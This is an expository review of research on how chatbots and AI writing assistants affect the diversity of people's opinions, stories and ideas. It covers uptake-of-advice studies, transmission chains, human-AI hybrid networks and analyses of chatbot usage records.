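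A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and her colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of about 0.39. In a 2019 paper, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one of their experiments, the average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. The forecasters described earlier, who had advice from a personal AI, gave it a weight between those two averages.

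The last column of the table shows how much of the original standard deviation would remain if everybody received the same answer once and moved towards it by that weight.

| Source and task | Uptake weight | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, many kinds of task | 0.39 | 61% |
| Logg and colleagues, estimates with advice from an algorithm | 0.45 | 55% |
| *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, forecasts | 0.41 | 59% |
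| Jiang and colleagues, opinions in a debate | 0.16 to 0.25 | 75% to 84% |

Ilan Yaniv found in 2004 that people discount advice more when it is further from their own estimate. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. National security professionals in one of Logg's experiments relied on an algorithm less than ordinary participants did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Noah Castelo and his colleagues found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective.

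Most advice experiments use questions with a correct answer, which gives people a good reason to move, since combining two independent guesses at a bull's weight is usually more accurate than relying on one. That reason doesn't apply to someone deciding whether it is wrong to eat animals, and the malaria charity experiment found no clear movement towards the model's answer. A plausible uptake weight is therefore about 0.3 to 0.45 for estimates and forecasts, and from almost zero to 0.25 for opinions people already hold. The 0.3 in the mixing example is probably too high for a moral question, but it may be about right for factual questions, including those on which moral opinions partly depend, such as how much pain a fish can feel.

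### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An autocomplete tool makes suggestions while people are still working out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Their answers to a later survey also leaned towards the assistant's position.

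A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, has since confirmed this result in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons, and participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci, who is quoted in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

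Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions also influenced people more than pre-written arguments did. Its explanation is that users in effect write the biased view themselves, and people tend to adopt positions they have put into their own words.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a change in the writing process that could matter more for fresh variance than the change in attitudes. People who write with an AI assistant spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the ideas on the screen. The man who grew up beside a slaughterhouse might accept a fluent sentence about animal welfare without ever thinking of the smell of the yard or the neighbours who worked there, so his text would contain none of his own experience.

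These experiments show more reliably than the chatbot conversations that people move towards a model's claims. They provide less evidence about the spread of opinions, because their main result is a shift in average attitudes. Jakesch and colleagues used one assistant that praised social media and another that criticised it, so the opinions of their participants as a whole may have ended up further apart.

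A single assistant can increase or reduce the variety of opinions on a two-sided question. Suppose 30% of people would praise social media if they wrote alone, and an assistant doubles that to 60%. The posts are then more evenly divided. If it instead doubles 45% to 90%, only 10% of posts take the other side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises a worry like the second case, that a single biased model could sway a whole population. It is hard to tell how much of this happens in ordinary use from experiments in which researchers chose the bias and made it strong.

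### Repeated use and lasting effects

Small biases can grow when people and models learn from each other. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, of University College London, tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2024. In one experiment, participants judged whether groups of faces were on average more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" slightly more often, about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer about 65% of the time.

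New participants then judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, compared with about a tenth in a version with human partners. Over many rounds, the judgments they made before seeing the network's answer also became more biased. The influence therefore carried over from one trial to the next, as in the mixing example when private views follow stated ones.

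Participants judged the average mood of a dozen strangers from ambiguous faces, and had no family or political reason to favour a particular answer. The network also had the same bias for everyone, unlike a chatbot that adjusts to its user. Glickman and Sharot's result is therefore most relevant to quick judgments on which people have no settled view. More encouragingly, working with an accurate algorithm made people's judgments more accurate.

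Some effects of conversational AI disappear within minutes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans advise strangers on real dilemmas. Participants either discussed one dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed text about it summarising points from the same models. The instructions barred the chatbots from recommending a decision and mentioned no particular values.

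People who had talked to a chatbot gave more importance to personal interests, such as achievement, and less to social ones than the readers did. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the researchers' scale and was in much the same direction with all three chatbots. On the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the difference was almost zero.

The participants moved in a common direction without becoming detectably more alike in their values or their advice. Their advice kept words and ideas from their conversations, but those conversations differed. This result fits *DeliberationBench*, though it is weaker evidence. The study had about 50 people in each group, so it could have missed a small convergence. The comparison group had also read AI-generated text. If that text made the readers' advice more alike, a similar effect among the chatbot users would not have shown up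 as a difference between the groups.

Other effects last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments for two weeks. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Researchers had instructed the chatbots in both experiments to change people's minds, but the chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had no such instruction.

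In the mixing example, variety kept shrinking only because private views moved halfway towards stated ones in each generation. If the effect of an ordinary conversation fades by the next task, private views hardly move, and opinions return to their earlier spread between conversations. But people who consult a chatbot every day may not leave enough time between conversations for the effect to fade.

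### Stance and partisan identity

A chatbot's claimed identity can change how people respond to it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Kim, Seckin and colleagues asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and state their position. Each participant then talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot claimed to share the participant's party and, separately, whether it agreed with the participant.

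Participants' own positions did not measurably change in any of the four combinations, but their feelings about the parties did. Before the conversation, people rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other one. Compared with people whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them, this gap fell by 5.3 points among those whose chatbot came from the other party and agreed with them. It fell by 3.1 points among those whose chatbot came from their own party and disagreed with them, mainly because they felt less warmly towards their own party.

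Of the original participants, 1,627 answered a second survey at least four weeks later, and all but one of the effects had disappeared. People who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still thought that their party's views were further from their own. If people who see their party as less united feel freer to disagree with it, this could preserve variety within the party, although the experiment did not test that.

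A smaller experiment varied the chatbot's stance without the party label. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps the environment. After talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, 59% changed their answer, compared with 31% after a balanced chatbot and 33% after one that always agreed. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

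The 33% is a useful warning about the other figures. A third of the students changed their answer after a chatbot had done nothing but support it, so much of the change in every group may reflect answers that were never firm. (Moving from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as a change.)

A chatbot that argues against each person's view can change many minds without making people's opinions more alike. The students began almost evenly divided, with 42 supporting the claim, 37 opposing it and 4 neutral. If all the supporters and opponents had switched sides, the group would still have been almost evenly divided.

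### Mixed networks of people and AI

Outside the laboratory, people also read and repeat what others say after using a chatbot. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, built small networks to study this. Each network was a five-by-five grid, and each position held a statement on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. At the start, about 14 statements were yes and 11 were no.

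In each round, a new participant at each position read the previous statements from that position and its neighbours. They chose the one that this group would most likely agree with, then rewrote it to fit the group's views better. The new version replaced the old one, and the process ran for eight rounds. One network had 200 participants, all human. A hybrid network had 100 people, with xAI's model Grok-4-Fast taking another 100 turns. Other networks used only Grok.

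Another AI model then coded each statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 for neutral, and the researchers used the variance of these numbers to measure disagreement. With 14 statements on one side and 11 on the other, the variance started at about 0.99. It ended at 0.45 in the human network, an average of 0.36 in the AI networks and 0.20 in the hybrid network, where statements that denied the link between red meat and disease disappeared.

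If this result held up, it would count against the view that people protect variety, because a network that was half human ended up with less variety than networks with no people. But the human and hybrid networks each ran only once. The AI networks ran 21 times, and the 95% confidence interval for their average was 0.22 to 0.49. If single human and hybrid runs vary as much as that implies, the gap between 0.45 and 0.20 could easily be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues call their results preliminary.

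Participants also had to say what the group would accept instead of what they believed, which pushed them towards agreement. When the researchers asked Grok for its own opinion in another 21 runs, the final variance averaged 0.57 instead of 0.36. This increase was nearly as large as the difference between the human and hybrid networks. People might also have preserved more disagreement if the researchers had asked for their own opinions.

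The human network lost more than half its variance without any AI taking part. Early statements contained personal opinions and vague wording, while later ones came closer to familiar public advice, such as eating a varied diet. A new person took over each position every round, so nobody could return to a view they had held before, as people can in a town where the same residents argue for years.

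### Do models change their minds as people do?

Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human participants. This works only if models respond to other opinions roughly as people do, and two tests from 2026 suggest that they don't.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment with models in place of its 341 participants. In the original experiment, people rated how far they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Twelve models received each person's demographic details and personality scores, and the ratings that person had seen.

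The researchers measured conformity as the correlation between how far someone started from the others' average and how far they then moved towards it. This correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. Compared with most of the models, people also chose to follow others whose views were closer to their own, which, along with their lower conformity, helps keep their opinions different.

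In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that changed their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each pairing a successful reply with an unsuccessful one to the same post. Eight models played the post's author and judged whether each reply would change the author's view. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.18.

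Low scores alone are weak evidence, because a person might also find it hard to guess what would change someone else's mind. The difference in which replies worked is more informative. Replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

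These results support the view that people do not resample AI outputs. People in these tests conformed less than most of the models and responded better to new material, so an unusual argument should survive longer among people than in a chain of models. The evidence is limited because people who post on ChangeMyView have asked to be challenged, and because Proma and colleagues tested only openly available models and gave them only brief descriptions of the people they were simulating.

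The same results weaken the evidence from simulations that use language models in place of people. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) used language models to play members of discussion groups who also consulted a chatbot. A neutral chatbot pulled like-minded groups away from extreme views, and a chatbot with access to the user's profile had the largest effect. But when Jiang and colleagues gave a chatbot the personal details of real people, those people's ratings changed by only 0.06 points more than with the standard version.

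If simulated people conform more than real ones, simulated groups will tend to converge too easily. This would also affect studies of whether chatbots and their users lock in each other's beliefs. Researchers can't fix the problem by scaling the results down, because the simulated people also start with opinions that don't match real people's. In the study by Proma and colleagues, some models began with a narrower range of ratings than the people they were playing, and others with a wider range.

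## Experiments on stories and ideas passed between people and models

Several teams have had people and models pass stories or ideas to one another, and have compared these hybrid groups with groups of only people or only models. When someone rewrites a story, researchers can see which details the person kept, dropped or made up. An opinion rating gives little information about what a person has added to a chatbot's answer, because it can only go up or down.

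### Better stories that are more alike

Youngblood and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a work departs from earlier ones, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. If a hundred writers each submitted a story about a lighthouse that falls in love with a ship, each story might be novel, but the set would have little diversity.

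Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI can improve individual stories while making them more alike. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea to start from, and some could ask for up to five. According to PsyPost's *New study on AI-assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*, access to several ideas brought less creative writers' stories up to the level of the most creative writers' stories. But the AI-assisted stories resembled one another, and GPT-4's ideas, more than the unassisted stories did.

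Youngblood and colleagues describe a similar result from a brainstorming study in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. People who worked without AI all came up with different ideas. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study, each person's own ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but the group's ideas became more alike, which users could not have noticed from their own lists.

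Doshi and Hauser's writers worked separately and didn't read each other's stories. If a second group had read those stories before writing their own, they might have copied the common elements and made their stories even more alike, or they might have grown tired of those elements and tried something else. We can't tell from a single session which would happen. Youngblood and colleagues make the same criticism of most of the studies behind the claim that AI narrows culture, which pool work that people produced independently and so leave out what happens when people learn from one another.

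### Transmission chains

To find out, researchers use transmission chains, which work like the game of telephone. One person produces something, the next receives it, changes it and passes it on, and so on down the line. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 with folk tales that people retold from memory. The tales got shorter, and unfamiliar details disappeared or turned into familiar ones. (Griffiths and Kalish's chain of language learners is a mathematical version of the same idea.)

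A person or a model can fill any position in such a chain. A chain of only people shows how much variety is lost without AI, which may be a lot. A chain of only models is the closest to pure resampling. Researchers can then add people to the model chain, or AI output to the human chain, and see what changes. A round in these experiments is not a full generation, because no model trains on the results.

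### Ideas from outside the group

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked a set of example ideas. In the control group, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other groups, ideas from ChatGPT replaced a few of the human ones ("low exposure") or more of them ("high exposure"), with or without a label saying they came from AI. Each new idea became an example for the people who followed. A chain restarted after 20 responses, and the researchers planned 175 chains.

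The researchers used a program to represent the meaning of each idea as a list of numbers, then measured how far apart the ideas were, with zero meaning identical. Without AI, the ideas became more alike as the chains went on. The typical distance between them shrank by 0.39 points per step, or about 7 points from the first response to the twentieth. With high exposure to AI ideas, the change per step was higher by 0.53 points when the AI ideas had no label and by 0.57 when they had one. The distance therefore grew by 0.14 to 0.18 points per step, which is probably too small to distinguish from no change. So it is safer to conclude that the AI ideas stopped the narrowing than that they reversed it.

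The ideas were also more varied overall in the high-exposure groups than in the control group. Low exposure had a much smaller effect, and only when the AI ideas had no label. Individual ideas were no more creative in either case, at least according to the researchers' automatic scoring system.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people in the control group were settling on one another's ideas, and that ChatGPT's suggestions interrupted this. ChatGPT had produced the suggestions without seeing any of the participants' ideas, so they added variation, much like the migrants in the drift model.

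This result appears to contradict Doshi and Hauser's because the two experiments compared AI with different alternatives. Doshi and Hauser's unassisted writers had seen nobody else's stories, while every participant in the control group here had just read six other people's ideas. AI made people's work more alike than if they had worked in isolation, but less alike than if they had been copying one another. The second comparison is more realistic in this respect, because hardly anybody outside the laboratory works in isolation.

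The participants also got the AI's ideas in different ways. Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask GPT-4 for a starting point, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw some ideas from ChatGPT among others. People who ask for a suggestion probably want to use it, but people who merely see one may use it as a reason to think of something else.

Among participants who rated their own creativity low, telling them which ideas came from AI weakened the link between seeing more AI ideas and submitting something similar. The label made no difference for those who rated their creativity high. The sample is unusual, since about three quarters of the participants came from a newsletter for creative professionals or a Reddit forum about interesting websites.

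The additional variety doesn't count as fresh variance either, because it came from a model. That doesn't matter to a group that needs more uses for a tyre, but it would matter if the resulting text were used to train the next ChatGPT, because the model could already generate the ideas that were new to the group. The result also depends on the model not seeing the conversation. A chatbot given the group's last six ideas might have suggested a seventh of the same kind.

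### The story of the lost key

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used networks instead of single chains. Each network was a five-by-five grid, and all 25 positions started with the same short story, in which a man called John can't find his front-door key, then hears it jingle inside, where his cat has been playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a new contributor at every position read the neighbouring stories, chose one, and elaborated on it creatively.

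One network consisted of 625 people and another of 625 calls to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The researchers describe a third network as half human and half AI, although their totals imply that people took 254 of its 625 turns, or about 41%. Participants did not know that AI might have written some of the stories.

Shiiku and colleagues measured diversity by comparing the words in the stories, giving more weight to words that few other stories contained. Averaged over all the rounds, diversity was highest in the AI-only network (0.88), followed by the hybrid network (0.86) and the human network (0.82). But during the experiment, diversity fell by 0.034 in the AI-only network and rose by 0.098 in the hybrid network, which finished with the most varied stories.

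The words "John", "cat" and "keys" survived to the end only in the human network. In the AI-only network, the original plot about John and his cat soon disappeared, and the stories kept moving in the same direction, towards outer space, with words such as "celestial" and "dreams" taking over. In the hybrid network, people kept characters and objects while GPT-4o added new material, which may explain why that network kept producing different stories.

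Here the model invented more than the people did, and people contributed mainly by remembering. Sceptics of resampling usually expect the opposite, with people providing the new material and models repeating what already exists.

Greater variety also did not mean higher quality. Human judges gave the AI-only stories an average of 3.6 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.5 for the human network and 2.3 for the hybrid one. The hybrid stories improved over time, but readers who wanted one good story would have done better with GPT-4o alone.

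The main weakness is that the researchers seem to have run only one network of each kind, since 25 positions and 25 rounds account for all 625 turns. Stories in a network influence one another, so a chance event early on can affect hundreds of later stories. If one person had made the cat die in round three, stories across the whole grid might have turned out differently. The experiment on red meat and disease had the same problem with its human and hybrid networks.

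*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* adds support for this result with a larger experiment on the same kind of task, involving 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. Diversity again declined in AI-only networks, and hybrid networks were again the most diverse. People in hybrid networks also wrote more varied stories than people who worked only with other people. AI didn't necessarily make them more inventive, because they received more varied stories to begin with and people in these experiments tend to keep what they receive.

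Combining different models, such as GPT and Claude, in one network had part of the same benefit. This fits Hodel and West's finding that retrained models do better when they learn from models unlike themselves.

### The search for a hidden word

Stories have no correct answer, so when a group's stories become less varied, it is hard to tell whether the group has lost something or found what it was looking for. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, used a task where this is easier to tell. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and each guess was scored by how close its meaning was to the hidden word's. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In the group versions, the player in each new round saw only the best guess so far and its score.

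When one person played a whole game alone, about 86 of the 100 guesses were different words, compared with 58 in hybrid groups of people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 37 in Gemini-only groups. The solo figure somewhat overstates how varied people's guesses are, because a person playing alone can remember which words she has tried, while a new player in a group can't know what the others guessed. But groups of people, with a new player each round, also used more varied words than the hybrid groups.

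Gemini stayed close to the best guess it had been given, even if that guess was poor, and did so in 99% of rounds when it played only with copies of itself. In games where the answer was "compass", it tended to get stuck guessing musical instruments. People made bigger jumps between guesses when the score was low and smaller ones when it was high. Their jumps gave Gemini better places to search, and hybrid groups got closer to the hidden word than all-human or all-Gemini groups, although the human groups had caught up by the last rounds.

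People in hybrid groups also used a wider variety of words than people in all-human groups, and Gemini used a wider variety than it did on its own. The hybrid groups were still less varied than the all-human ones because Gemini took about half of the turns.

Adding a second model raised the average best score less than adding people did. A mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.1 scored 73, compared with 64 or 65 for either model alone and 88 for people and Gemini together.

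Variety fell over the rounds in the human and hybrid groups, which was probably a good sign in this task. Once a group has found that "map" scores well, it makes sense to try related words such as "atlas" and "north" rather than unrelated ones. Convergence on a moral question is much harder to defend as progress, because there is no such score.

People can also preserve a useful discovery after the AI that made it is no longer involved. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment that included three AI agents among the founders of a population of learners. The agents used a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 discovered alone. The strategy spread to the people who learned from them and persisted through four more rounds with only human participants.

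### One person in a chain of models

In most of these experiments, people and models did the same job, but people who write with a chatbot usually divide the work, and how they divide it matters a great deal. Chenyi Li, who also led the word-search study, tested this with another team in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They split the writing of a short story into six stages. The first contributor planned the story, the second drafted it, the third reviewed the draft and the fourth revised it. Two more contributors then reviewed and revised it again. Each contributor saw the original writing prompt and the work from the previous stage.

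The researchers ran some chains entirely with people, using a different person at each stage, and some entirely with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the others, people filled a single role and the model did the rest. The researchers used four prompts and aimed for six chains per prompt in each version of the experiment. After discarding some unusable work, they had 427 stories, counting each chain's draft and two revisions separately, and 333 people had contributed to them.

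Diversity here means how much a story differed in meaning from the stories that other chains of the same kind produced from the same prompt. Across the draft and the two revisions, it averaged 0.53 for all-human chains and 0.19 for all-AI chains. Human judges rated the AI stories more creative, giving them 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the human stories.

The table shows how diversity changed in each kind of chain. The final figures for the all-human and all-AI chains are estimates, calculated from the averages assuming that diversity changed evenly from version to version.

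| What people did | Human turns per chain | AI stages after the last human turn | Change in diversity from draft to final version | Final diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6 | 0 | −0.11 | about 0.48 |
| Revised | 2 | 0 | +0.23 | 0.40 |
| Planned | 1 | 5 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Wrote the draft | 1 | 4 | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| Reviewed | 2 | 1 | small rise | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0 | – | +0.02 | about 0.20 |

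(At one point the paper's text attributes the 0.40 to people who reviewed. That is a slip, because the same passage gives reviewers 0.21, and the charts show that the higher figure belongs to people who revised.)

People who revised added the most, but they got two turns and no model edited the text after them, while people who planned got only one turn. The difference between 0.40 and 0.36 was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). A single human plan followed by five AI stages therefore added nearly as much as two human revisions.

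Revision may also have made the stories less creative. The stories that people revised had the lowest average creativity rating of the four hybrid versions, at 4.5, and those that people reviewed had the highest, at 5.3. With about two dozen chains of each kind, Li and colleagues could not establish that the hybrid versions differed in creativity.

### What the model wore away

Drafts that followed a human plan and drafts that people wrote from an AI plan started with similar diversity, roughly 0.40 and 0.35, compared with about 0.18 for all-AI drafts. Two rounds of AI review and revision then removed about 30% of the diversity advantage from human plans and more than half of the advantage from human drafts.

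The likely reason is that the model changed wording more readily than plot. Li and colleagues had another AI model classify how each contributor changed story elements such as characters and events. In the all-AI chains, 44% of the changes were paraphrases and another 10% added detail to existing elements. People rarely made these kinds of changes. They more often removed an element (14% of their changes) or turned it into something else (8%). People most often invented new elements (51%), but this made up 37% of the model's changes too.

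A plot idea from a human plan can survive five rewordings, but the phrasing of a human draft can't, and the person who wrote the draft was working from the model's plot. Someone who tells a chatbot about the smell of the slaughterhouse next door and asks for an essay is like the planner. The chatbot will probably smooth out his sentences, but the essay may still mention the smell. Someone who asks the chatbot what to say about slaughterhouses and then writes it up in her own words is like the drafter. If she then asks the chatbot to polish the result, much of what she contributed may be lost.

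Reviewers added almost nothing. They could suggest changes but not make them, and Li and colleagues found that the model mostly ignored the suggestions. Youngblood and colleagues describe a similar result from chains in which people and models wrote computer code together. Replacing the human who selected the best version with an AI cost nothing, so long as a human still wrote the instructions. Many people who use chatbots at work read what the model has produced, ask for a few changes and approve it. On this evidence, that kind of oversight might catch errors, but it would do little for variety. (Participants also enjoyed reviewing less than writing.)

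The all-human chains lost more diversity between draft and final version than any of the others, but still had the most at the end. One of them shows how this can happen. The prompt was about an AI becoming conscious, but the draft described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned the sleeper into an AI waking into its first stream of consciousness. Judges thought the new version was much more creative, and it fitted the prompt better, but it was also closer to what the other chains were writing about.

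Even so, two human chains with the same prompt could differ completely. In one human chain, scientists were afraid that their AI would wake up. Two of the all-AI chains each produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

Li and colleagues think the small rise in diversity in the all-AI chains came mostly from paraphrasing, which can increase the difference a program measures between two stories even when their plots stay the same.

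The researchers also used moderately low randomness and the same random seed every time, which probably made the model more repetitive than it had to be. When they raised the randomness and changed the seed for each call, or gave each copy of the model its own invented character, the all-AI stories became more varied, but still less varied than the human ones. They tested only this one model. A newer one might start with more varied output, given the trend that Wright and colleagues found, but that alone would not stop it from gradually removing what people add.

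### Why people came last in one experiment and first in another

The human-only stories were the least diverse in Shiiku and colleagues' networks but the most diverse, by a wide margin, in Li and colleagues' chains. Both results can be right because the experiments began differently.

All the contributors to a network inherited the story of John and his key. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive a story with ten elements and keep eight. Their versions share at least six elements if they received the same story, but may share none if they received unrelated ones. When people keep most of what they receive, the similarity of their versions therefore depends on the similarity of the stories they started with. In Li and colleagues' all-human chains, a different person planned each story from only a prompt, and participants in one chain never saw another chain's work.

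The experiments also measured diversity differently. Shiiku and colleagues counted shared words, which favours writers with large vocabularies. Two stories about a researcher and his lost daughter could score as very different if one called her "Elena, his only child" and the other "the little girl he had buried". Li and colleagues' measure compares meanings and would be more likely to place the two close together. Because the measures differ, a diversity of 0.88 in one experiment isn't comparable with 0.53 in the other.

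A third difference is that the models behaved in nearly opposite ways. GPT-4o soon abandoned the original story, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly preserved and reworded what it received. The instructions may explain this. Shiiku and colleagues asked GPT-4o to elaborate creatively with new details, and repeated the request for 25 rounds. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to revise a story in response to a review, and did so only twice. Because the models also differ, it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

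The starting point matters most for the dispute about resampling. People who first think for themselves about eating meat, and only later discuss it, resemble Li and colleagues' separate chains. Their views vary from the beginning, and talking removes only some of that variety. If everyone instead begins by asking a chatbot, the answer becomes their shared starting point, like John and his key. People will add to it but also keep much of it, and the more they keep, the more alike their views will be. By this reasoning, whether people think before or after consulting a chatbot could affect variety as much as how far they trust its answer.

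### Longer chains and retrained models

Li and colleagues used the same GPT-4 Turbo model from the first stage of their chains to the sixth, without retraining it on the stories. The models in the other experiments with people were not retrained either. When stories in an AI-only network became less varied, they were moving towards the model's existing biases, as languages move towards the learners' prior in Griffiths and Kalish's chains. This was not model collapse, because the model itself had not changed. Le's experiments and those of Hodel and West retrained the models but did not include people.

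Retraining could increase or reduce variety. If a company trained its next model on stories with human plans, the training data would contain a wide range of plots told in rather similar prose. The new model might then produce more varied plots than the old one did, but fewer unusual words. Counting rare words, as Le did, would then show a decline even though the plots had become more varied.

Two rounds of revision are also too few to show where the loss stops. If every two rounds of AI revision removed 30% of the remaining advantage from a human plan, about half of the original advantage would be gone after four rounds and more than 80% after ten. But the loss might also stop after two rounds, if the model replaces the phrasing in those rounds and never changes the plot. The results fit both possibilities. The 25 rounds in Shiiku and colleagues' experiment are enough to show a trend, but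 that experiment began with one story and had new human contributors throughout.

Each contributor took part only once. In the discussion of an earlier version of the paper, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, the researchers point out that people outside the laboratory meet repeatedly and choose whom they spend time with, whereas everyone in the experiment had a fixed place on a grid. Participants who tired of stories about outer space, for example, couldn't move closer to people who preferred stories about cats.

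Li and colleagues' participants had at most 20 minutes for their stage, so they could use what they remembered but had no time to go out and learn anything new. This limit matters less for fiction, where people can make things up, than for facts. These experiments measure what people can think of on the spot, which is only part of what they might add.

They also required people to work without AI, and not everyone complied. Li and colleagues discarded 40 of the 467 stories. Some contributors admitted using AI, and some texts had appeared on the page without any typing. Several participants in different chains had submitted nearly the same story, about a dragon and a world without pain, that was unrelated to the prompts. The researchers suspected that it came from an outside source and removed it, along with the later versions that built on it. Outside an experiment, such stories stay in circulation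 for other people to read.

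## Records of use: whether human variety has fallen since chatbots spread

Li and colleagues could exclude stories that their participants had not written themselves. Researchers who study the web can rarely exclude chatbot text, because they don't know which texts a chatbot wrote. If online writing becomes less varied, the reason may be that people have started to think alike, or that they think as they always did but let chatbots do more of the writing.

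### What a record has to show

Suppose 100 people write to a newspaper each year about eating meat, and one year 20 of them ask a chatbot to write the letter. Those 20 letters will probably resemble one another, which would make the full set less varied even if nobody had changed their mind. The loss of variety would matter to a company that trained a model on the letters, but it wouldn't show that people's opinions had narrowed.

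The worry that chatbots have made human writing less varied is realistic. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that nearly all the studies that compared vocabularies found model text less varied than human text, although two found the opposite. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites an estimate that models generated 21% of the peer reviews at a recent major academic conference. It also reports a 70% shift from essays that took a side to essays that stayed neutral when writers used AI extensively. But the writers' opinions may not have changed, since a student can let a chatbot turn her case against zoos into a balanced summary and still oppose zoos.

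A convincing record therefore has to capture what people themselves say or do. It also needs a comparison that rules out other causes, such as a trend that began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Changes in text length can be mistaken for changes in variety. A ten-word comment may use ten different words, but a thousand-word comment has to repeat "the" and "of" many times. If a researcher divides the number of different words by the total, a forum whose comments get longer will appear to lose variety. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws, for a similar reason, an earlier finding that conservative speech on Reddit had narrowed more than progressive speech. A measure that doesn't depend on length showed no such narrowing in six million comments, and no unusual change at ChatGPT's release. The two camps had become more like each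 other, but that had ended before ChatGPT arrived.

Scientific prose has not clearly narrowed either. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* covers 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. Their vocabulary became more varied, by measures that correct for length. The amount of phrasing that papers share began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back at its historical level by 2026. Chatbots may have written some of this prose, so the result is better evidence about the conference's papers than about its authors.

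### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Messages people type to a chatbot are closer to what a researcher needs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used them to look for a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn the reinforced beliefs from what those users write. They predicted that the loop would reduce the variety of users' ideas and might eventually entrench false beliefs.

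The data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as many others, because most of these came from software using the site automatically. An AI model then listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup", for a total of about 5.4 million. The main analysis used the 2.5% of these concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

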